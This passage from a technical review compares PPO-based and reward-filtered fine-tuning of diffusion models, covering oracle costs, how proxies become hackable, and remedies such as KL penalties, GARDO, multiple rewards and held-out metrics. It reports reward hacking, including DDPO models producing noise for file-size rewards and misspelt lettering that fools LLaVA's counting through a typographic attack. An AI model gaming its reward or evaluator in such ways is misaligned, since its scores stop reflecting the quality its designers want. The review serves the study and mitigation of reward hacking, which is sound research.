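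VIDD's results show that weighted imitation can beat PPO when it uses the denoising steps and an improving model. For each noisy sample $x_t$, VIDD draws the next one, $x_{t-1}$, from an occasionally updated copy of the model. The oracle scores the network's guess of the finished sample before and after this step, giving $v_t$ and $v_{t-1}$. VIDD then trains the model to make the step more probable, with a weight of $\exp((v_{t-1} - v_t)/\alpha)$, so steps that improve the expected outcome count for more. VIDD does not need trajectories from the current model, and some of its samples come from the original pretrained model, which keeps them varied.

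This extra information may require many more oracle calls. The DNA model takes 128 denoising steps, and scoring both ends of every step would take up to 256 calls per trajectory, compared with one for DDPO. The tables compare final rewards, not rewards at equal numbers of calls. VIDD's lead is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform DDPO when each call is a laboratory experiment.

### PPO with a fixed oracle budget

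*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods given the same limited number of oracle calls. Each method fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality, with an aesthetic predictor as the black-box oracle. PPO with a KL penalty learned directly from the oracle's scores. The other methods used the scored images to train a differentiable approximation of the oracle, then followed its gradient, with a bonus for images on which the approximation was uncertain.

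PPO reached an average aesthetic score of 6.63. SEIKO, an earlier method that sends the gradient back through the denoising process, reached 7.49 or 7.80, depending on how it measured uncertainty. Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, reached 7.87 with either measure. SQDF avoids the long chain of denoising steps by using a second network to predict the finished image from a partly denoised one in a single step, and it reuses old samples from a buffer. PPO's results varied most between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the others.

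The experiment had no filtering arm, so it can't rank the two routes, but it shows that PPO may be a poor choice when oracle calls are scarce. A model that imitates the oracle can score any number of new images without more oracle calls. However, the choice of oracle probably favoured this approach, because the aesthetic predictor is a linear function of image features from CLIP, a standard vision model, and should be unusually easy to imitate. Docking software or a laboratory assay may be much harder to imitate.

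### What each route costs

PPO's extra gradient passes matter less when each oracle call takes longer. Black and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion takes about 4 seconds to generate an image on an A100 GPU. If a gradient pass takes as long as three forward passes, PPO training adds about 12 seconds per image. Filtering that keeps the best of every four images and trains on each kept image ten times adds about half a second per image generated. With an instant oracle, PPO therefore takes about 3.5 times as long per oracle call. If each call takes a minute and the calls run one after another, PPO takes only about 18% longer.

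The number of rounds matters more when the oracle is very slow. If a laboratory needs a week to score a batch of any size, DDPO's 195 rounds would take almost four years. The five rounds of Black and colleagues' filter would take five weeks, and a single offline round would take one week. PPO can use larger batches to reduce the number of rounds, but it then makes fewer updates from the same number of oracle calls.

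The table summarises the compute required for a model with 50 denoising steps. The number of gradient passes for the filter is based on keeping the best of every four images and training on the kept images ten times.

| Cost | PPO through the denoising steps | Reward-filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle calls | One per trajectory, with new calls every round; needs many calls per prompt over the run, or a group of images per prompt in each round | $1/a$ per kept sample, where $a$ is the kept fraction; a single round can make all its calls in parallel |
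| Rounds for 50,000 calls | 195 in DDPO | One offline, or five with 10,000 images each |
| Gradient passes per oracle call | 50 | 2.5 |
| Memory and storage | All intermediate samples and their log-probabilities; also the pretrained model's predictions if there is a KL penalty | Finished samples only, or one intermediate sample each for P-GRAFT |
| Tuning | Clip range, baseline or group size, batch size, learning rate and KL weight | Kept fraction, number of rounds and updates per round; also the handover point for P-GRAFT |

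## How each route comes to exploit the proxy

Most experiments comparing PPO with filtering use the oracle's score to evaluate both. If the oracle is a proxy, a rising score can mean that the model is improving or that it is exploiting the oracle's errors. Most documented cases of this exploitation come from PPO and related policy-gradient methods, but filtering can also cause it through a different mechanism.

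### What makes a proxy hackable

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, define the problem formally and credit the definition to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. Let $r$ be the proxy and $r^*$ the quality that the designer wants. The proxy is hackable with respect to the pretrained model $p_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r^*(x)] < \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[r^*(x)] \quad \text{for some } p \in \arg\max_{p'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p'}[r(x)].$$

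In other words, at least one model with the highest possible proxy score is worse than the pretrained model at what the designer wants.

The text reader shows why one such model is enough. It gives the maximum score to any sign with the right letters, whether the shop behind the sign looks real or is a grey smear. A model that draws beautiful signs and one that draws smeared signs can both reach that maximum, and the score does not steer training toward the beautiful ones.

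The definition concerns perfect optimisation, which no training run achieves. Most oracles for images and molecules are probably hackable in this sense, so in practice it matters more how far a run can raise the score before quality falls. The definition also requires quality to end up below that of the pretrained model, so it excludes a run that improves the images and then loses half of the improvement. Such a run still exploits the proxy in the wider sense.

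### Cases

When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, the model trained with DDPO eventually stopped producing recognisable animals and produced high-frequency noise instead. JPEG can hardly compress noise, so noise comes close to maximising this reward. The oracle measured file size exactly, but the researchers also wanted a picture of an animal, and the reward did not include that.

In another of their experiments, the model exploited a weakness in the judge. They used DDPO to train it on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and based the reward on LLaVA's description of each image. In one case the model drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. LLaVA is vulnerable to such typographic attacks, in which writing inside an image overrides what the image shows. Producing misspelt lettering was apparently easier for the model to learn than drawing the right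 number of animals.

Black and colleagues saw a slower decline when they trained on ImageReward and checked the results with the aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training. The images were still good after 20,000 oracle calls. By 25,000 calls, the aesthetic score for "Four wolves in the park" had begun to drop, while the other three prompts showed no clear decline.

He and colleagues measured the side effects of the text-reading reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 600 steps of Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, the text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the score on HPSv3, a model of human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The images for each prompt became about 17% less varied, and they had blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts. The model also got worse at drawing the requested objects, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

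*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that training on models of human preference tends to settle on a few styles, colours and templates. It also reports that the damage is usually worse with rule-based checks such as GenEval and can start very early, with backgrounds disappearing or becoming repetitive. This makes sense, because a preference model responds to the whole picture, while GenEval checks only the requested objects and their attributes.

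### Drift under PPO

Ratio clipping limits each update but not the total distance from the pretrained model, so without a KL penalty the drift can grow quickly. If each iteration shifts the mean of a denoising step by 1% of its standard deviation in every coordinate of a Stable Diffusion latent, the KL for that step is 0.82 nats after one iteration. KL grows with the square of the distance, so if all 195 iterations of a DDPO run push in the same direction, the total shift is 1.95 standard deviations per coordinate and the KL is about 31,000 nats. If the directions were random, the KL would be about 160 nats. A systematic oracle error pushes in a consistent direction because it rewards the same feature in every batch, but a genuine improvement also pushes in a consistent direction.

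Fresh sampling makes PPO's exploitation of the proxy worse. Suppose one image in 1,000 triggers an oracle error that raises its score. About 23% of batches of 256 images contain such an image, and PPO makes the steps that led to it more probable. Once the share reaches one in 100, about 92% of batches contain one. The new images also vary the exploit, so training can select the versions with the most inflated scores. This reinforcement weakens only when nearly every image for a prompt uses the exploit and they all score about the same.

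Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, measured drift using points on a two-dimensional spiral called a Swiss roll. The reward is 1 if a point falls within a vertical strip and 0 otherwise. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model with DDPO and with DPOK, the policy-gradient method that adds a trajectory-KL penalty. They then estimated the KL divergence of the generated points from the data, not from the pretrained model.

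The last column of the table gives the smallest KL needed to produce each reward. These values are calculated with 52% of the data inside the strip, the same share as for the pretrained model's points. Raising that share takes the least KL when every point inside the strip becomes more likely by the same factor.

| Model | Share of points in the strip | Measured KL from the data | Smallest possible KL |
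|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0 |
| DPOK | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| DPOK | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| DPOK | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DDPO | 1.00 | 2.97 | 0.65 |

DDPO achieved a perfect reward, but its divergence was more than four times what that reward required. The reward is the same everywhere inside the strip, so it does nothing to preserve the part of the spiral that lies there. But Gao and colleagues report only DDPO's final result. An earlier checkpoint with 80% of its points in the strip might have been as close to the data as DPOK was, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of stopping earlier.

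### Selection errors under filtering

A filter can exploit an oracle without any search for its weaknesses, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise them. Let the score be $r = r^* + e$, where the true quality $r^*$ and the error $e$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Keeping the top 10% raises its mean by

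$$1.755 \times \sqrt2 = 2.48.$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average they contribute equally to a high score:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r = \frac r2.$$

True quality therefore rises by 1.24, and the other 1.24 of the score's increase is error. A larger pool does not change this proportion. If the trainer keeps only the top 1%, the score rises by 3.77 and true quality by 1.88.

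With errors of this kind, filtering still improves the model, but by less than the scores indicate. Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the oracle scores 99% of outputs exactly right, and their quality follows a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are worthless outputs with a quality of −3, which the oracle scores at 10. If the trainer keeps the top 10%, all the worthless outputs pass and make up a tenth of the training set. The set's average score is 2.62 and its average quality is 1.32, so filtering still raises quality substantially. If the trainer keeps only the top 1%, the training set consists entirely of worthless outputs.

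A single round of filtering can only reweight what the model already produces. If the filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the pool, any kind of output can become at most $1/a$ times as common in the training set as it was in the pool. So an exploit that appears in one of every 1,000 outputs makes up at most 1% of the training set when the filter keeps 10%. The fine-tuned network may generalise from these examples and produce the exploit more often, but it was not trained on any variations beyond those in the pool.

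Repeated rounds remove this protection, because the limit becomes $1/a^2$ after two rounds and $1/a^3$ after three. In the example with worthless outputs, these outputs make up 10% of the samples after the first round if the model fits the training set perfectly. A second 10% filter then keeps only these outputs, so the average score rises from 2.62 to 10 while true quality falls from 1.32 to −3.

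The best evidence of drift after filtering comes from page layouts. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model that arranges elements such as text blocks and figures on a page, using an oracle that rewarded low misalignment between the elements. They also computed the FID (lower is better) between the generated layouts and a test set of real ones.

| Method | Misalignment, free generation | Misalignment, given element types | FID, free generation | FID, given element types |
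|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.094 | 0.088 | 8.32 | 4.08 |
| GRAFT | 0.064 | 0.068 | 10.68 | 5.04 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained model does the last half | 0.071 | 0.072 | 9.24 | 4.55 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained model does the last quarter | 0.053 | 0.064 | 9.91 | 4.67 |

GRAFT reduced misalignment by about a third, but its layouts became less like real ones, as measured by FID. This shows that filtering moves a model away from its data even when it implicitly applies a KL penalty. The pages didn't necessarily get worse, because any departure from typical layouts can raise the FID, even one towards neater pages. The size of this shift also depends on the method, since P-GRAFT with the later handover had both lower misalignment and a lower FID than GRAFT.

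### Comparisons at equal score or equal KL

None of the studies described here compares exploitation in the two routes at an equal proxy score or an equal KL divergence from the pretrained model. Anil and colleagues ran both routes on text-to-image generation, but their main results report only the VQAScore. DDPO did not raise that score, so the routes' side effects could not be compared at an equal improvement. Black and colleagues showed images from each method's last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate, which equalizes neither the score nor the KL divergence.

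Comparing the routes at equal KL is hard even in principle. The KL introduced by filtering is easy to calculate for the kept samples, but not for the model trained on them. For PPO, one can compute the trajectory KL, but this is only an upper bound on the marginal KL. It is more practical to compare the routes at equal proxy score, using human ratings or independent measurements to assess quality.

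The two example oracle errors suggest that the answer depends on the oracle. The next table compares a single 10% filter with the optimum of the KL-regularised objective at the same marginal KL of 2.30 nats. It assumes that both methods reach their targets exactly, which neither does in practice.

| Oracle error | Method | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as variable as quality | Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
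| Normal, as variable as quality | KL-regularised optimum | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| 1% worthless outputs that score 10 | Top 10% | 2.62 | 1.32 |
| 1% worthless outputs that score 10 | KL-regularised optimum | 6.49 | −1.69 |

With normal errors, the regularised optimum gives higher quality than the filter at the same KL. With rare large errors, it does much worse because it weights samples by the exponential of their score, so worthless outputs take up 63% of the distribution. The filter treats a score of 10 like any other passing score. Clipping rewards at a quantile would reduce PPO's disadvantage by removing the extra weight on the extreme score, and a second round of filtering would remove the filter's advantage.

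### The claim that repeated rewards cause hacking

PPO usually applies the same final reward to every denoising step. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that this repetition is a fundamental cause of reward hacking. In their view, early steps are too noisy to have much connection with the final score, and late steps can only adjust details, so rewarding all steps equally encourages shortcuts that increase the accumulated reward.

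In the policy gradient derivation, each trajectory receives its reward once. Multiplying every step's gradient by that reward gives the exact gradient of the expected final score, so the objective contains no accumulated reward to exploit. Even if the oracle's score did count once for each of 50 steps, the total would be 50 times the score of the finished image, and the same images would maximise it. The optimum is therefore hackable because of the oracle, however training distributes the score across steps.

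A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Rewarding steps that had little to do with the outcome adds noise to the updates, and without a penalty this noise can add to the drift. Training the last steps also lets the model adjust fine textures, which may be where an image scorer is easiest to exploit. The layout results fit this explanation, since leaving the last quarter of denoising to the pretrained model gave better alignment with less drift. Filtering doesn't assign rewards to individual steps, so which steps get trained may matter more than whether they share a reward.

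Yan and colleagues' method, SGPO, uses a different reward in each of three stages. It rewards early denoising steps for moving away from the starting noise, gives middle steps the oracle's score plus an exploration bonus, and penalizes late steps for moving away from the pretrained model's output for the same prompt. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared them on other measures. This is a good design because it holds the proxy score nearly constant.

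| Method | Aesthetic score | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.51 | – | 0.916 | 21.29 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.15 | 0.897 | 20.99 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.31 | 0.793 | 21.12 | 0.643 |
| DDPO with SGPO | 5.97 | 49.36 | 0.998 | 21.56 | 0.653 |

SGPO did better than DDPO on every other measure, but it changed three things at once. Its late-stage penalty directly discourages drift, so it would probably help even if repeated rewards were harmless. In an ablation with PickScore as the reward, adding the late stage to the middle one raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.239 to 0.244. It also slightly lowered the Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety, from 22.61 to 22.19. Testing the claim itself would require applying the unchanged oracle score to the middle steps only,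 without a bonus or a penalty. The ablations did not include such a run, and the table has no reward-filtering method.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the most common remedy, and He and colleagues provide evidence of both its benefit and its drawback. The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 steps with the text reader as the reward and 2,000 steps with GenEval. The runs labelled "no penalty" and "KL penalty" subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by its standard deviation. He and colleagues found that omitting this division slightly reduced the loss of quality on its own, which they attribute to less amplification of scoring noise.

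| Reward | Method | Score on that reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Pretrained model | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text reader | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text reader | KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text reader | GARDO without its diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text reader | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
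| GenEval | KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the KL penalty, HPSv3 ended above the pretrained model's level on both tasks, but the model learned more slowly. The penalty also slowed learning in a counting experiment. Trained on prompts for one to nine objects, the model reached an accuracy of 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 0.41 with a weight of 0.04. The smaller weight barely reduced its accuracy on ten objects, a number not in the training prompts (0.27, compared with 0.28 without a penalty), but the larger weight reduced it to 0.09.

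These runs compare models after equal numbers of steps, so the penalised models also had lower proxy scores and may have looked better only because they had optimised the proxy less. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty at similar rewards and saw similar exploitation in both. They concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long the model takes to reach that level of exploitation, but they judged this by looking at images and did not measure it. Black and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2023. They cited work by Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton on learned reward models as suggesting that KL penalties may be no better than early stopping, and chose their checkpoints by hand instead.

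At an aesthetic score of about 6.0, DPOK, which has a KL penalty, kept almost all of the pretrained model's diversity and had a much lower FID than DDPO. Its PickScore was slightly higher, but its ImageReward was clearly lower. The FID seems to measure distance from the pretrained model's own images, since the table gives no FID for that model. A penalty on leaving the pretrained model should reduce that distance almost by definition. So the penalty preserved diversity better than stopping DDPO at the same score did, but it did not reliably preserve quality.

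There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because a small KL doesn't mean little exploitation. The regularised optimum has the smallest marginal KL of any distribution with the same proxy score, so no early-stopped model with that score can have a smaller one. But if exploiting an oracle error is the way to raise the score with the smallest increase in KL, the penalised model will exploit it.

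An experiment by Gao and colleagues with small images from CIFAR-10 may be an example of exploiting the proxy. They rewarded large JPEG files and trained with DPOK until the average file size rose from 1.10 to 1.30 kilobytes. Despite the KL penalty, the FID rose from 29.90 to 107.99, and about 15% of the images contained a lot of noise. Turning a minority of images into noise was apparently easier than adding detail to all of them. If the other 85% had kept their original size, each noisy image would have needed only about 1.3 extra kilobytes to account for the whole gain.

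The penalty also preserves the pretrained model's faults. Gao and colleagues repeated the Swiss-roll experiment with a poorly trained starting model, whose KL from the data was 0.68 instead of 0.17. DPOK reached a reward of 0.80 with a KL of 1.03, compared with a KL of 0.38 when it began from the good starting model. Their own method, which penalises distance from the data instead of from the pretrained model, reached the same reward with a KL of 0.42. However, it requires suitable training data, which users of a pretrained model may not have.

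### Penalising only suspicious samples

To avoid the slow learning, GARDO (He et al.) applies the KL penalty only where the proxy looks untrustworthy. An image's suspicion score is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image of a sign beats 95% of the batch on the text reader but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest scores.

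It also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the KL between them exceeds a threshold or a set number of steps has passed. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in a vision model's features, which favours good images that differ from the others. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

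With both rewards, GARDO scored about as high as training without a penalty and lost much less quality, though HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27 with GenEval. GARDO did well on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but it uses both to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer tests.

The reason for GARDO's speed is less certain. GARDO used a penalty weight of 0.04 on about 10% of the images, or 0.004 on average, while the ordinary KL run used 0.01 on all of them. A run with a uniform weight of 0.004 might also have learned faster, but the main comparison doesn't include one. It also doesn't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the moving reference.

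The moving reference brings back the problem the penalty was supposed to solve, because the model can move a permitted distance from each new reference, so total drift has no limit. The longer text-reader run is consistent with this. Between steps 600 and 1,400, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87. These changes are small, but they match the pattern that exploitation would produce. The selective penalty also depends on scorers that do not share the proxy's errors, and such scorers may not exist for a docking score or a laboratory assay.

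### Several rewards at once

Another approach is to train on several rewards with different weaknesses. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced images with the right objects but hardly any background. Adding HPSv2.1, a preference model, preserved the objects and made the scenes richer. Exploitation started later and was less severe, but it still became dominant after enough training, so they also recommend early stopping. The evidence is visual, as it is for their remarks on KL penalties.

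Training on several rewards at once also limits the gains on individual rewards. With GenEval as the only reward, Liang and colleagues' method reached a GenEval score of 0.976 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they combined GenEval with HPSv2.1 and an image–text similarity score, the GenEval score reached 0.924 after the same number of iterations. HPSv2.1 reached 0.313, compared with 0.364 when it was the only reward. He and colleagues had a similar result when they gave the text reader a weight of 0.8 and the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward 0.1 each. The text score rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which used the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward only to decide where to apply the penalty.

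A sum of several rewards is still a proxy. It can be hackable even if each scorer catches some of the others' errors, because the model may find images that score well on all of them or lose a little on one to gain a lot on another. Using several rewards also works in principle for filtering. Sun and colleagues' first filter in CRAFT required an image to beat its rival on three scorers, which is stricter than a sum because a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another.

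### Held-out metrics

Because the proxy cannot show when quality has begun to fall, early stopping needs another signal, such as a held-out metric that plays no part in training. The aesthetic predictor served this purpose in the experiment with the four wolves. A held-out metric is less useful the more its errors overlap with the proxy's.

*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how a held-out metric can mislead. Ou, Si and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and evaluated it with three other measures. Their method, VMPO, minimises the variance of the log-weights that would turn the model's samples into samples from the KL-regularised optimum. When the samples come from the current model, VMPO has the same gradient as ordinary KL-regularised training. VMPO has two versions, which differ in how they assign rewards to intermediate steps.

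| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.237 | 0.033 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| Group-relative policy gradient | 0.268 | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| VMPO, return-to-go version | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| VMPO, difference version | 0.282 | 0.497 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

The difference version of VMPO scored clearly highest on ImageReward. It also had the lowest diversity, a third below the pretrained model's, and the weakest match between images and prompts. ImageReward and HPSv2 were both trained on human preferences, so they may well reward the same styles and miss the same flaws. Ou and colleagues interpret the drop in diversity and prompt match as a sign of reward hacking.

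The return-to-go version scored slightly higher than the policy gradient on the training reward and lost less of the original diversity (16% compared with 27%). Models with nearly the same proxy score can therefore differ considerably in how much they lost in other respects, and detecting the difference requires a measure unlike the proxy. For images, such measures include diversity within a prompt and human ratings. A held-out metric stops being independent once researchers repeatedly use it to choose checkpoints or settings, because they are then also selecting for its errors.
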